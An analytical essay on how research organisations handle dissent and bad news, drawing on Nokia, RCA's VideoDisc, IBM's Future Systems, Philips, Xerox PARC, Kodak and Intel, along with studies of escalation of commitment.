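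Larger surveys suggest the same thing, but what they measure is less specific. A poll of 845 line managers, cited in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, found that only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win* describes a survey of 6,000 employees in one Microsoft business unit, where 13.6 percent said they spoke up on more than 10 of 15 topics, which included company strategy. Some of the others may have had no complaint about the topics they didn't raise.

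Hardly any of this evidence is about research scientists, who may be more outspoken than consultants or bankers. The young scientists Barry Barnes wrote about did sometimes clash with their superiors, but over instructions about their own work. Their own work was also what most of the selective speakers in the New York interviews felt able to discuss.

### Fear at Nokia

The best-known study of silence in a technology company is about Nokia, the Finnish firm that led the world in mobile phones when Apple released the iPhone in 2007. Nokia's smartphones ran on Symbian, an operating system designed for earlier and much simpler devices. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed 76 people, including top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, to find out why such a strong company responded so badly between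 2005 and 2010.

Vuori and Huy found that top managers feared competitors and disappointing shareholders, while middle managers mostly feared their superiors and rival groups inside the company. Some interviewees remembered senior people shouting at subordinates. Managers who called a target unrealistic also risked looking unambitious.

The two fears made each other worse. Top managers pushed for new phones quickly without fully explaining how serious the external threat was. Middle managers felt the pressure but didn't see the reason for it, so they protected themselves by staying quiet or sending optimistic reports upward. Most top managers lacked the software background to spot a promise that engineers could not keep, so they overestimated the organisation's abilities and demanded still more.

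This affected the software most. Nokia needed a modern operating system, which would take years to build, and new models to sell within months. Because the reports from below were too optimistic, top managers thought they could have both. They put resources into the next phones and too little into the long-term software work. They knew Symbian was inferior but were reluctant to admit it publicly in case investors, suppliers and customers left. In 2011 Nokia adopted Microsoft's Windows Phone as its main smartphone system, and in 2014 it sold its phone business to Microsoft.

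Fear may explain less of the decline than this account suggests. The interviewees were looking back on a famous failure, and it is more flattering for a middle manager to remember being afraid to report the problems than to remember not knowing about them. Vuori and Huy also had no comparison company. By many accounts, Apple's employees were frightened of Steve Jobs, yet Apple did very well. Apple's leaders may have understood the technology well enough to notice a bad report, but in that case much of the difference between the companies comes from their leaders' technical competence.

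Other phone makers, including BlackBerry, Palm and Motorola, also lost ground to the iPhone and to phones running Google's Android, and they probably did not all have Nokia's emotional climate. Yves Doz and Keeley Wilson, in *Ringtone* (2017), put more weight on earlier decisions at Nokia, especially a 2004 reorganisation that made product groups compete for shared resources. Nokia also maintained dozens of incompatible versions of its software, so outside developers had good reason to prefer writing apps for Apple, however candid Nokia's middle managers were with their bosses.

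The study is much better evidence of how bad news went unreported within Nokia than of why the company failed. Honest reports might have led Nokia to give up on Symbian a year or two sooner, but no one knows whether that would have been soon enough to save the company.

### Carrying on after bad news

Managers may hear the bad news and still spend more. In escalation of commitment, people put more into a failing project because they have already invested in it or are responsible for it. This idea is often used to explain long industrial failures such as RCA's videodisc and IBM's superconducting computer. Psychologist Barry Staw's original experiment, described in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), was about research funding.

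Staw gave 240 business students the history of an invented company with two divisions, one for consumer products and one for industrial products. Half of the students chose which division should get $10 million for research and development, read how both had done over the following five years, and then divided another $20 million between the divisions. The other half made only the second decision, after reading that a different executive had made the first. In each half, some students read that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly.

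| | Chosen division did well | Chosen division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Someone else made the first choice | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

The figures are the average amounts the students gave to the division chosen the first time. An even split would have been $10 million, and only the students who had made that first choice themselves and seen it fail gave much more. Staw attributed this to self-justification, since their first decision would look right if the division recovered.

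A less damning explanation is that the two groups had different preferences. The students who picked consumer products presumably did so because the case had convinced them it was the better division, while many of those told about somebody else's choice would have picked the other one. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in *Preference-Based Escalation* (2009) that the effect of responsibility largely disappeared once they took people's own preferences into account. Preference can't fully explain Staw's results, because students who had made their own choice gave it almost $4 million more after bad results than after good ones. But they may have thought that a division they believed in needed the money most when it was struggling.

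Michael Bowen had raised a related objection in 1987, that the bad news in these experiments was usually ambiguous, so carrying on was not clearly a mistake. Early bad news about a core bet is often just as ambiguous. People seem to do better when the feedback is clearer. Howard Garland, Craig Sandefur and Anne Rogers (1990) gave petroleum geologists a drilling decision and found that the geologists became less willing to continue as the number of dry wells rose. A dry well is plainly evidence to a geologist about the next one, whereas researchers can more easily blame the failure of one ceramic recipe on that recipe alone.

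Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined several decades of studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and found a weaker form of the same effect. People do tend to be more committed to a course of action if they were responsible for the first decision, but this is one influence among many. Much of that research used students and invented companies, so nobody's career was at stake.

Denial can also spread to people who never chose the programme. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou models people who care about how hopeful they feel about the future and can choose to ignore bad news. Wishful thinking is contagious in this model when it harms others. If a chemist's colleagues refuse to see that the ceramic is failing, they will go on spending the money that could have saved her job. Her prospects get worse, which makes the truth more painful and gives her more reason to ignore it too. Once she has talked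 herself out of her doubt, she has none to hide from her manager, and an anonymous survey wouldn't find one.

Some of the best evidence from real organisations comes from banks, which have to decide when to admit that a borrower will not repay. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput, in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. Departures of outside board members, who had not made the loans, had no such effect. New managers can blame losses on their predecessors, so some may have written off more than they needed to. Still, the chemist may get a better hearing from a director who inherited the ceramic programme than from the one who started it.

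## How have labs held on to failing bets despite internal warnings?

A failing programme can survive a change of chief executive. The American electronics company RCA changed its chief executive three times while developing the VideoDisc, a machine that played films from plastic discs. The last of the three new chief executives, Edgar Griffiths, disliked the project but still put the machine on sale. Engineers at RCA had warned for years that parts of the plan would not work, and engineers at IBM gave similar warnings about an even more ambitious project. At the Dutch company Philips, a researcher who was at odds with his director kept unprofitable work going with the owner's support.

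### RCA's VideoDisc

RCA had led the American radio and television industry for decades when its researchers began looking for a successor to colour television in the mid-1960s. James Hillier, who ran the central laboratory in Princeton, had watched the product divisions ignore or mishandle several of the lab's inventions. He decided the lab had to develop the next big product itself, so that the rest of the company would see it as "a life raft not an albatross". The lab chose a machine that would play recorded films through a television set, and groups across RCA were soon working on rival versions. Graham (1986) reconstructs the project in *The Business of Research* from company documents and more than 40 interviews.

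| Version | Who backed it | How it worked | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holotape | A research team in Princeton, then the marketing staff | A laser read holograms pressed into plastic tape | RCA showed it to the press in 1969 and cut its funding in 1972 |
| Magtape | Engineers in the Consumer Electronics Division | It recorded and played magnetic tape | RCA gave it up in 1974 |
| VideoDisc, early design | The Princeton lab's management | A stylus read a metal-coated disc, copied from a master that an electron beam had recorded | It never worked reliably |
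| VideoDisc, final design | A Records Division team and a Princeton materials specialist | A stylus read a carbon-filled disc, copied from a master that a diamond tool had cut | RCA launched it in 1981 and ended it in 1984 |

The lab had technical reasons to prefer a disc. Discs are cheap to copy, and in 1965 the lab's representatives went on record saying that magnetic tape would always cost too much for a mass market. According to Graham, the lab and the patent-licensing office also had more to gain from VideoDisc than anyone else at RCA. In 1971 RCA stopped making computers and wrote off $250 million. About 40 percent of the lab's staff had been supporting the computer business, and the disc gave many of them new work.

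The Consumer Electronics Division in Indianapolis wanted tape, which it thought would be much easier to develop in time. In RCA's own market research, people also liked the idea of being able to record. The Records Division accepted the disc but objected to how the lab planned to make it. Al Stancel, its manager of recording engineering, predicted that the electron beam would never be good enough for commercial use. His colleagues doubted that a factory could apply three microscopically thin coatings evenly to millions of discs. Stancel wanted to improve the mechanical methods that record companies already used.

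The lab's researchers answered with calculations showing that a mechanical cutter could not make marks small enough for video. Stancel could carry on anyway because the division had its own engineers. In the winter of 1971–72 he hired Jerry Halter, whose mechanical cutting project the lab had just closed. William Webster, by then head of the lab, objected that a parallel effort would weaken the main one. By late 1972 Halter's small team had a disc that played in colour, and it was only about three months behind Princeton.

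Senior managers did not always see what the researchers thought. In 1969 the lab drafted a presentation for Robert Sarnoff, the chief executive, that put the lowest possible price for Holotape at $550, the cash at risk at up to $60 million and the launch in June 1974. The marketing staff rewrote it with a target price of $450, an investment of $35 million and a launch in early 1972. The lab may also have withheld information, as its opponents accused Webster of trying to keep a study that favoured tape from reaching top management.

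In *VIDEODISK*, a chapter of his memoirs, Sonnenfeldt describes taking charge of the disc project in 1974 and asking the lab for every disc it had. Out of hundreds, fewer than a dozen played at all, and none lasted the half hour per side that the researchers had claimed. When he invited Sarnoff to pick discs from the piles and try them, Sarnoff called him just another engineer who wanted to keep his toys forever.

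The electron beam never produced a master without defects, and the machine that RCA ordered to coat the discs made worse ones than the researchers had made by hand. Sonnenfeldt finally shut down the equipment for making experimental discs, hoping that desperation would produce new ideas. Within three weeks Len Fox, the materials specialist, told him about an experiment from two years earlier. Fox had mixed carbon into the plastic and got a rudimentary picture without a metal coating, but his manager had calculated that it could never get much better. The picture did improve substantially, and soon afterwards Halter could cut clean masters with a diamond. RCA used both methods in the product it sold.

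The Records Division had been right, and because it could fund experiments as well as write memos, its dissent eventually led to a disc that worked. But the supporters of tape had been right about something more important. Once people could buy films on tape, a disc player that couldn't record had little to offer them. RCA itself had begun selling a video recorder from the Japanese company Matsushita in 1977. Sonnenfeldt wanted to test the disc in selected shops for about $40 million before RCA risked the $1 billion he expected a national launch to cost. Griffiths instead announced a national launch just after *Fortune* had criticised his caution.

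RCA stopped the project in 1984, under yet another chief executive. Sonnenfeldt puts the operating losses at more than $600 million, on top of $150 million for research and development.

Escalation of commitment explains only part of this. Griffiths had not started the project, and he had cut its budget by 60 percent. In November 1976 he let the company's senior executives vote on whether to continue it. His staff expected them to reject it, but twelve voted to continue, one voted against and five abstained. If Sonnenfeldt is right about the *Fortune* article, Griffiths was protecting his reputation as a leader rather than defending an old decision. But Sonnenfeldt had resigned from the project in anger at Griffiths, so he is not a neutral witness. Graham's less personal explanation is that RCA had staked so much of its reputation as an innovator on the disc that backing out probably looked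 like the greatest risk.

In her book, Graham mostly blamed RCA itself, especially the rivalry among its divisions and a lab that pushed its own technology to secure its funding. In a 2016 presidential address to business historians, published in 2017, she said RCA was not entirely to blame for its difficulties. RCA had long made other American manufacturers license its radio patents as a package. When the Justice Department forced it to stop in the 1950s, it sold similar packages to Japanese companies, and that income supported the lab into the 1980s. The lab therefore had a steady reason to prefer whatever it could patent, even if RCA's factories couldn't make it. RCA also stayed out of foreign markets to avoid competing with its licensees, some of which became its most dangerous rivals at home.

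She also suspects that lawyers encouraged RCA to buy unrelated businesses, such as frozen foods and car rental, to grow without more antitrust trouble. The evidence is thin because legal advice is confidential and many government records from the period are still classified. The licensing argument is stronger. It helps explain how the lab could insist for years on a method the factories did not want, although it doesn't explain why RCA skipped a market test.

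### IBM's Future Systems

At the end of the 1960s, computer hardware was getting cheaper very quickly. According to *Advanced Future Systems*, to keep its large profit margins IBM needed new ways to use the extra computing power. Smotherman's *IBM Future System (FS)* describes how a 1971 task force under senior executive John Opel chose a radically new design called Future Systems to replace System/370, IBM's main line of computers. The company's technical committee had already warned that a new architecture would be at least as big an undertaking as System/360, the computer family IBM had announced in 1964.

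The central idea was a single-level store. Programs usually have to track whether their data is in fast memory or on a disk, and move it between the two. With a single-level store, a program uses the same kind of address for all its data, and the machine locates it. This makes programs easier to write, but customers would have had to convert their existing ones.

Some people at IBM saw problems very early. *Computer Systems* reports that the computer scientist John Cocke discussed them with members of a forerunner project in summer 1971. In 1972 engineers at two IBM sites argued that they should not have to build every layer of the design, and they won a compromise. The system's architects thought this was a "power play" by engineers who wanted more responsibility. The architects may have been partly right, but calling a technical complaint a power play is also an easy way to dismiss it.

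The most detailed criticism came in November 1974 in a signed internal memo, *Analysis of Selected Aspects of GRAD* (GRAD was one of the project's code names). Sowa (1974) argued that the new operating system had no foundation because IBM had not settled the basic conventions that its compilers, editors and databases had to share, such as how one program describes its data to another. Without these conventions, each team had made its own assumptions, which usually conflicted.

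Sowa thought the single-level store was a valuable idea but found no team planning to use it for anything System/370 could not do in roughly the same way. It also hid where data was stored, which programmers working on a large database need to know because a poor choice about how to read the data could make the system ten times slower. If the machine broke down, nobody could move a disk to another computer and carry on.

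IBM planned to build the components separately and join them at the end. It had estimated the schedule from the amount of code, but Sowa pointed out that the number of possible interactions between components grows much faster than the amount of code. Even counting only pairs, ten components can interact in 45 ways and twenty in 190. He recommended assigning most of the staff to improving System/370 while ten of the company's best designers worked out the foundation together in one place.

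Sowa also had a commercial objection. IBM's biggest customers would need faster computers well before 1980, so the company would have to sell them an improved System/370. He expected that such a machine could run 8 million instructions a second by 1977. Nobody who owned one would then go through an expensive conversion to get a Future Systems machine that ran 4 million.

Secrecy made it hard for such doubts to spread. IBM had split the description of the hardware into 15 confidential documents, and a programmer with permission to read about the addresses had to justify separately a request to see the instructions. Few people could have known enough to criticise the whole design. In the spring of 1974, a group from IBM's Cambridge Scientific Center and consultants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed all of it. They questioned the schedules and the organisation, among other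 things, and recommended starting with a basic system and adding features gradually. IBM rejected the recommendation because it did not fit the existing schedules or organisation.

Some employees responded in other ways. One drew a comic book about the task forces that managers kept setting up to solve each new crisis. Another, according to *The Adventures of Task-Force Tim*, arranged a transfer to Palo Alto because he would rather be in California if the project collapsed. In a 1993 book by Charles Ferguson and Charles Morris, quoted by Smotherman, a former top executive recalled that "outspoken criticism became politically dangerous" for the first time. Yet Sowa signed his memo, and by his account it circulated widely within IBM. Criticism may have been safer by then, since the schedule had already slipped several times.

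IBM cancelled Future Systems in February 1975. Sowa thinks the memo probably hastened the decision but was not the main reason for it. The largest planned machine ran old programs many times faster by emulating a System/370 than it ran anything in its own new mode. Smotherman adds that System/370 was selling well and that memory and disk prices had not fallen as far as the planners predicted. So the bet failed partly because of a price forecast that none of the critics' technical arguments had addressed.

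IBM's Future Systems project reputedly cost more than $1 billion. IBM had also cancelled work on System/370 so that it would not compete with the new system. After IBM cancelled Future Systems, its engineers rebuilt an existing System/370 model with the circuits meant for the project and delivered it in 1977. Sowa believes that IBM could have sold a similar machine two years earlier.

Some of the Future Systems work survived. A group in Rochester, Minnesota, met the project's designers several times while planning a smaller business computer, and adopted many of their ideas. The group's System/38, which reached customers in 1980, had a single-level store, and so did the successful AS/400 line that followed. The idea worked once a team built a simplified version for one small machine, which is close to what the reviewers had recommended when their advice was rejected.

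### The Philips X-ray department

The critics at RCA and IBM had little power over the people they disagreed with, but Albert Bouwers, who led the X-ray group in the Philips research laboratory between the world wars, had much more. Philips started out making light bulbs, and X-ray tubes were a natural next step because they too are glass bulbs with the air pumped out. *Tensions within an Industrial Research Laboratory* (2003) describes how the group succeeded technically but failed financially.

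Bouwers was at odds with Gilles Holst, the laboratory's director. The study treats this as both a clash of personalities and part of a wider difficulty among Philips researchers in reconciling their professional goals and status with the company's strategy. A director can normally settle such a dispute by moving people or money, but Bouwers had won the support of Anton Philips, the company's owner, and was able to continue his X-ray research despite its financial failure.

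Protecting dissenters from management, which might have helped at RCA and IBM, can also be expensive, as the Philips case shows. A team with guaranteed support can carry on even if its results never improve. The director also finds it harder to compare projects when one of them no longer has to compete for money on the same terms as the rest. Bouwers may have cared as much about the science as Halter did at RCA, but Halter had a small budget and a rival team to measure himself against, while Bouwers had the owner's support.

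Whether Anton Philips made a mistake depends on the time horizon. Philips is now mainly a health-technology company, and X-ray equipment is one of its established products, so the early work may have been worth more than its financial results suggested at the time. But the company might have entered the business later, at a lower cost, by buying a firm that already knew how to make the equipment.

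### What these histories leave out

Anyone who knows how VideoDisc ended can pick out the warnings that came true. Graham's book is partly protected from this hindsight because Richard Rosenbloom of Harvard Business School set up the study in 1976, when RCA still expected to sell the disc soon. He wanted people to describe what they were doing before they knew whether it would look wise. The early start also kept in the story losing projects that a later historian might have left out as dead ends. But for the project's last years Graham had to rely on a few key interviews and published sources, and Sonnenfeldt wrote his account long afterwards.

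The evidence from IBM is also mixed. Sowa wrote his memo before the cancellation, so it shows what a critic thought at the time. But his best story comes from a preface he added later. He says that in 1973 he went to a presentation about the largest Future Systems machine, which had sixteen circuit boards, each with as much circuitry as a System/370 computer. The machine would be only about three times as fast as one of those computers, so Sowa asked why IBM didn't build sixteen of them instead. The presenter glared at him. His account may well be accurate, but people tend to remember the questions they asked that turned out to be good ones.

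The critics were also wrong about some things. Sowa predicted "with absolute confidence" that IBM would end up building the new operating system step by step, but three months later the project no longer existed. Rex Isom, chief engineer of RCA's Records Division, supported Stancel's campaign against the electron beam. In 1969 he had also preferred Holotape to the disc, partly because he thought the equipment would be three to five times cheaper. RCA dropped Holotape after its estimated price rose from $450 to about $750.

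Companies strongly influence which failures researchers can study. RCA opened its files to Graham on the condition that it could review and correct the factual narrative, though the interpretation was hers. The Philips study draws on the company's own archives. Graham notes that accounts of failed innovations are even rarer than accounts of successful ones, although far more innovations fail. A project that managers stopped after six months because someone raised a good objection will seldom leave much of a record, so the cases in which dissent worked best may be the hardest to find.

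Historians also have little reason to write about people who objected to a project, lost the argument and turned out to be wrong. Without those cases, nobody can tell how well warnings predict failure. Suppose a company runs 100 large projects and 30 fail. Employees strongly object to 27 of the failures, but also to 63 of the 70 successes. A historian who studies only the failures will find an ignored warning in nine out of ten and may conclude that the managers should have listened. But the failure rate was 30 percent both for projects with a warning (27 of 90) and for those without one (3 of 10), so the warnings did not help predict which projects would fail.

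RCA's colour television could easily have become one of the missing cases. The company invested $132 million in it, and the public showed little interest from 1954 to 1960. An executive who wanted to give up in 1959 could have cited five years of poor sales. But in the 1960s it became the mainstay of RCA's consumer business, and Graham found that people at the company still judged new products by that experience when deciding what to do about VideoDisc.

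## How have lab managers brought disagreement into the open?

The critics at RCA and IBM had to find their own ways to be heard, and their memos and rival experiments often reached senior managers late. Some managers have tried to make criticism a normal part of the work. Bob Taylor at Xerox held a weekly meeting where researchers criticized each other's ideas. Vincent Learson at IBM set two of his managers against each other. Kenneth Mees at Kodak thought researchers should choose their own problems, and Andy Grove at Intel wanted employees to challenge anyone, whatever their rank. All four companies did well for a long time, but they had many other advantages, so a better test of each practice is whether it changed a particular decision.

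### Taylor's meetings at Xerox PARC

Robert Taylor led the Computer Science Laboratory at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which opened in 1970. The lab built an early personal computer, the Alto, in 1973. Every Tuesday at 11 a.m. the whole lab met. One member talked for about an hour, and then the others criticized the talk. It was the only meeting Taylor required people to attend. Speakers set the rules for their own session, as a card dealer names the game, so the meetings became known as Dealer. A photo caption in the Computer History Museum's *The PARC Computer Science Laboratory (CSL)* calls the feedback "frank and sometimes brutal".

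Taylor later turned the idea into a rule that managers should make researchers debate regularly and let them tear one another's ideas to pieces. Roy Levin, who worked for Taylor for 19 years, added in *A Perspective on Computing Research Management* (2007) that managers must not let researchers attack one another personally. If researchers think they will lose their colleagues' respect over a half-formed idea, they will stop bringing such ideas to the meeting.

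Taylor also had a method for arguments that got stuck, which he explained to the columnist Michael Hiltzik in the Los Angeles Times article *How Bob Taylor assembled the team that invented personal computing*. In a "Class One" disagreement, neither person can explain the other's view to the other's satisfaction. In a "Class Two" disagreement, both can. Taylor thought people could work together despite a Class Two disagreement, so he tried to turn every Class One he came across into a Class Two.

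Any manager can bring a disagreement into the open by having each side state the other's case until the other side accepts it. Suppose a chemist in a battery lab says that the ceramic will crack, and her director restates this as a complaint about the factory's quality control. She replies that she thinks any ceramic will crack, however well the factory makes it. They still disagree, but they now know what they disagree about and can design a test for it.

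Former members remember more about what Dealer was like than about which decisions it changed. The clearest changes of mind at PARC came from experiments. IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) describes how Larry Tesler tried to prove that the computer mouse was a bad idea. He brought in people who had never seen a computer, had them edit text with the cursor keys for an hour, and then gave them a mouse. Within a couple of minutes they had stopped using the keys. Tesler changed his mind, and so did most of his colleagues. He had less success arguing for simpler editing software. By his account, programmers gave up their complicated designs only after customers complained.

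Taylor's lab left a detailed record of one debate, about which programming system its members should use. Some worked in Mesa and others in Lisp, and another PARC group had developed Smalltalk. In June 1978 Taylor gave the question to a group of six, and *Minutes of 6/19 PE Group meeting* (Deutsch, 1978) records how they approached it. Before comparing the systems, they listed the features a good one would need. They rated each feature as essential, useful or marginal, and as easy or hard to provide. They decided not to measure which features people used, because nobody was going to pay for that, so they based the ratings on experience and imagination.

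The list broke a quarrel about favourite languages into smaller questions, some of which the group could answer. The group estimated that Lisp would run three to six times slower than Mesa, but a machine then under development was supposed to be about five times faster than the Alto, so speed alone was no reason to reject Lisp for the next couple of years. Other questions stayed open. When Peter Deutsch proposed giving a built-in editor second priority, Warren Teitelman, who had spent years on Lisp, replied that he was serious about it, and they postponed the question to the next meeting.

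The lab then built Cedar, which was based on Mesa but adopted some of Lisp's best features, such as automatically reclaiming memory that a program no longer needs. Thirty years later, Taylor hardly remembered the debate and could not say what Cedar had led to, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (2008).

Taylor wasn't a computer scientist and didn't pretend to be one, so the lab's members had no need to flatter him on technical questions. But he strongly believed that computing should move toward giving each person a machine with a good display, and he hired people who found that idea exciting. They argued much more about how to build such machines than about whether to build them. PARC researchers also had to persuade colleagues to join their projects, which is hard when an idea is unfashionable. Most people who passed the screen of Richard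 Shoup's colour painting system stopped to look, and the system later won an Emmy. But PARC did not renew the contract of Shoup's collaborator, Alvy Ray Smith, and Shoup carried on alone.

Agreement inside the lab did little to persuade Xerox. In August 1976 the company turned down a proposal to sell a mass-produced version of the Alto. The next year PARC staged an elaborate demonstration in Florida for Xerox's senior managers and their wives. Taylor had not been invited and watched from behind a spotlight. He recalled that the women sat down and tried the machines while the men stood against the walls, and he thought the men saw typing as secretarial work. One Xerox executive asked him why IBM wasn't doing the same work as PARC if it was so important.

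A PARC demonstration had worked better in 1974, when a Xerox committee was about to reject laser printing in favour of another technology. When Jack Goldman, the head of research, heard this, he flew the vice-presidents for planning and marketing to California on the Monday night, showed them PARC's laser printer, and had them back for the meeting on Wednesday morning. The committee chose the laser, and IEEE Spectrum estimates that the profits more than repaid Xerox's spending on PARC in its first ten years. Goldman knew who was deciding and when, but Taylor was much better at leading his own researchers than at dealing with his superiors. His long quarrel with Xerox looks a lot like a Class One disagreement.

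### Learson's contest at IBM

In 1960 IBM sold several lines of computers that could not run each other's programs. Customers who outgrew a small machine had to rewrite their programs for a larger one, and IBM had to provide separate software, and often separate printers and tape drives, for each line. The division that made large computers and the one that made small computers increasingly competed for the same customers.

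Fred Brooks was planning the 8000 series, a new line of computers for IBM's large-computer division. Learson, the executive over that division and the small-computer division, had doubts about it. Early in 1961 he brought in Bob Evans from the small-computer division as Brooks's boss, and told him to build the 8000 if it was right and do something else if it wasn't. Evans soon decided it wasn't right, and wanted IBM to design a single family of computers for the whole market, from small office machines to large scientific ones, that would all run the same programs.

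Compatibility had drawbacks. The cheapest machine would have to carry out the same instructions as the most expensive one, and designers of the largest could not tailor the instructions to gain speed. Programs written for IBM's existing computers would not run on the new family without extra help. The 8000 series was also much closer to being ready, and Brooks argued that dropping it would delay IBM by years. Evans answered that IBM could improve its existing machines enough to keep customers from leaving before the new family was ready.

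Brooks and Evans fought over this for months. Brooks later said they took the dispute to IBM's corporate management committee twice. He won the first time and Evans won the second, and Brooks came to think Evans had been right. IBM cancelled the 8000 series in the spring of 1961. Evans then astonished Brooks by asking him to lead the planning of its replacement.

After the opponents of the 8000 won the argument, IBM still had to decide what to build instead, and the small-computer division remained attached to its successful 1401. Late in 1961 IBM set up a committee called SPREAD, with 13 members from different parts of the company, including Evans and Brooks. Its first chairman was John Haanstra of the small-computer division. The members moved into a motel in Connecticut, away from their regular jobs, and finished their report at the end of December. They recommended a family of compatible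 processors with standard connections for printers, disks and other equipment. Top management approved the plan in January 1962, and IBM announced the result, System/360, in April 1964.

Haanstra's division had helped write the plan, but he later came to doubt it. When a competitor brought out a machine in late 1963 that could take over programs from the 1401, he pushed for an improved 1401 instead of the smallest System/360. The engineers met his objection by making the new machine able to imitate a 1401. His objection was a good one, because customers did not want to rewrite their programs. The ability to imitate a 1401 became an important selling point.

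Of the four companies, IBM offers the best evidence that a practice changed a decision, because it dropped a well-advanced product line and put billions of dollars into the alternative. Copying Learson would mean picking a capable critic from outside the programme, giving that person the authority to stop it, and letting both sides appeal to someone above them. Evans believed in his case, unlike the critics whom managers sometimes appoint to argue a side. But the contest was not quite fair, because Learson already doubted the 8000 series and chose its judge from a rival division. If Brooks had not won the first round, the contest could easily be seen as a polite way of cancelling a project. The evidence also comes from people who knew that System/360 had been a triumph, and fewer people would probably admire the contest if it had ended in a commercial disaster.

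### Mees and the choice of problems at Kodak

Mees's simpler remedy was to give senior people less say. In 1935 he ranked people by how well they could choose a lab's research. He put the person doing the research first, followed by the head of the department. He said the research director was "probably wrong more than half the time", a committee was wrong most of the time, and a committee of vice-presidents was wrong all the time. Sturchio (2020), in *Festschrift*, reports that the list became a standard text for Kodak's scientists.

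If a lab took this literally, researchers who doubted the main approach could try another without persuading anyone first. Kodak gave such researchers some protection. When George Eastman hired Mees in 1912 to set up the lab, Mees got permission to publish results freely and to stay out of the daily business of the factory. He reported directly to Eastman, who approved his budget, rather than to a committee of vice-presidents.

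Mees also started weekly morning conferences, each on a practical problem such as colour photography. Researchers from different departments attended along with people from production, so the researchers could learn early if the factory would struggle to make something, whereas at RCA the people who knew about manufacturing worked in another division and were fighting the lab. Conferences like Mees's are probably the easiest of the four practices to copy, because they only require a regular time and the right people.

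Kodak followed the ranking only partly. Researchers had a good deal of freedom, but within a field that somebody else had chosen. For the first few decades, nearly all of the lab's work concerned photography or the materials it needed. Mees believed in teamwork and thought a lab had to rely on well-trained people of average ability, whose work should fit its common purpose. Eastman, as Mees recalled, wanted new products and profit and did not care about science for its own sake.

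Kodak's researchers could sometimes follow a result outside photography. In 1929 Kenneth Hickman was studying vacuum distillation as part of an effort to dry film better. He found that the technique could concentrate vitamins from fish oil, and within a few years Kodak had set up a vitamin business. This is decent evidence that the lab let researchers pursue unexpected results, but it is weak evidence of how the lab handled dissent, because nobody seems to have opposed Hickman.

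Photocopying is a more awkward case for Mees. Chester Carlson, who invented the dry copying process that made Xerox's fortune, offered it to Kodak, which repeatedly turned it down. Elizabeth Brayer, a biographer of Eastman whom Sturchio quotes, attributes the rejections to Mees, a chemist evaluating what was basically physics. Mees himself estimated that a research director would get more than half of such decisions wrong, but he still made them himself.

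### Confrontation at Intel

Intel, founded in 1968 to make computer memory chips, practised what it called constructive confrontation. Employees learned to raise a problem directly with the person responsible, even a superior, and to attack the problem, not the person. Andrew Grove, who ran the company for many years, gave one reason in *High Output Management* (1983). In a fast-moving field, the people with the most authority often don't know the most about the technology, so they need junior specialists to argue with them. Grove wanted free discussion, then a clear decision, then full support from everyone. Those who had lost the argument had to support the decision but did not have to pretend to agree with it.

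The hardest test came when Japanese companies took over the market for DRAM, the type of memory chip that had built Intel's reputation. Intel's share fell from over 80 percent in 1974 to just over 1 percent in 1984. Robert Burgelman of Stanford studied Intel's exit from the market in *Fading Memories* (1994), using company records and interviews with its managers.

He found that Intel had largely left the memory business before its leaders decided to leave. Intel's products shared factories, and production planners divided the capacity according to each product's profit per silicon wafer. If a wafer of memory chips earned $1,000 in profit and a wafer of microprocessors earned $3,000, switching 1,000 wafers a month would add $2 million to monthly profit. Month after month, planners and middle managers moved capacity from memory to more profitable chips, without having to win an argument about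 what kind of company Intel was. By 1984 memory made up only a small part of sales, but top managers still described Intel as a memory company.

Intel's managers argued about memory at length and quite openly. In *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996), Grove recalled proposals for a giant factory, more advanced technology and specialised chips, and said the company kept losing money while they talked. Two shared beliefs protected the memory business. Engineers thought they needed memory chips to perfect their production methods, and salespeople thought customers wanted a full range of products. People could be blunt about the plans without questioning either belief.

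In mid-1985 Grove asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board fired them both. Moore said he would get out of memory. Grove suggested that they walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves. It seems to have helped to look at the problem as a newcomer would, as with the banks that wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers left. Most customers were not upset when Intel's salespeople told them, so one of the two beliefs turned out to be wrong.

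The production rule deserves more credit for Intel's exit from memory than confrontation does. But it had a serious gap because it didn't cover research, where memory was still taking about a third of the money when it brought in around a twentieth of Intel's revenue. Labs need people to argue about research projects largely because those projects have no profit per wafer to compare. A rule that favours today's most profitable product could also starve a new one before it has had a chance. Burgelman did most of his interviews after the exit had proved a success, so managers may have remembered the shift as wiser than it looked at the time.

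### Winners, losers and successors

| Company | Who could overrule whom | What the losing side did next | After the manager left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox PARC | Colleagues could decline to join a project, and Xerox could refuse to sell the result | The Lisp supporters got some of its features into Cedar | Former members took the meetings to other companies |
| IBM | Evans could stop Brooks's project, and a committee could overrule both | Brooks planned the replacement | Formal objections became a way to block plans |
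| Kodak | Mees could overrule researchers, and Eastman could overrule Mees | Few records of internal losers survive | The conferences continued under more layers of management |
| Intel | Anyone could object, but senior managers decided, while planners controlled factory space | Many memory engineers moved to microprocessor work | The culture weakened, by a later chief executive's account |

Giving Brooks the new job was perhaps the cleverest part of the IBM contest. It kept a talented designer who already understood the market, and it showed others they could fight hard for a losing proposal without ruining their careers. It was risky, since people tend to put less effort into a project they opposed. Brooks worked hard on System/360 and stayed until it was well under way, but he may have been unusual.

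Taylor left Xerox in September 1983. According to the Los Angeles Times column, PARC's new director provoked him into resigning, but his colleague *Butler Lampson* says in an interview that Xerox decided to fire him. Fifteen members of his lab followed him to the computer company Digital. Levin later ran that lab and then one for Microsoft, where all 40 or so researchers still met every week to hear a colleague's work. He thought such meetings could work with 50 or 60 people, perhaps a few more. Microsoft closed the lab in 2014, but *The Greek Tragedy of Industrial Computing Research Labs* (Singer and Malkhi, 2017) describes a group at the software company VMware that borrowed heavily from Levin's model. Taylor's methods have outlasted all the labs that used them, mostly because people who liked working that way took the methods with them.

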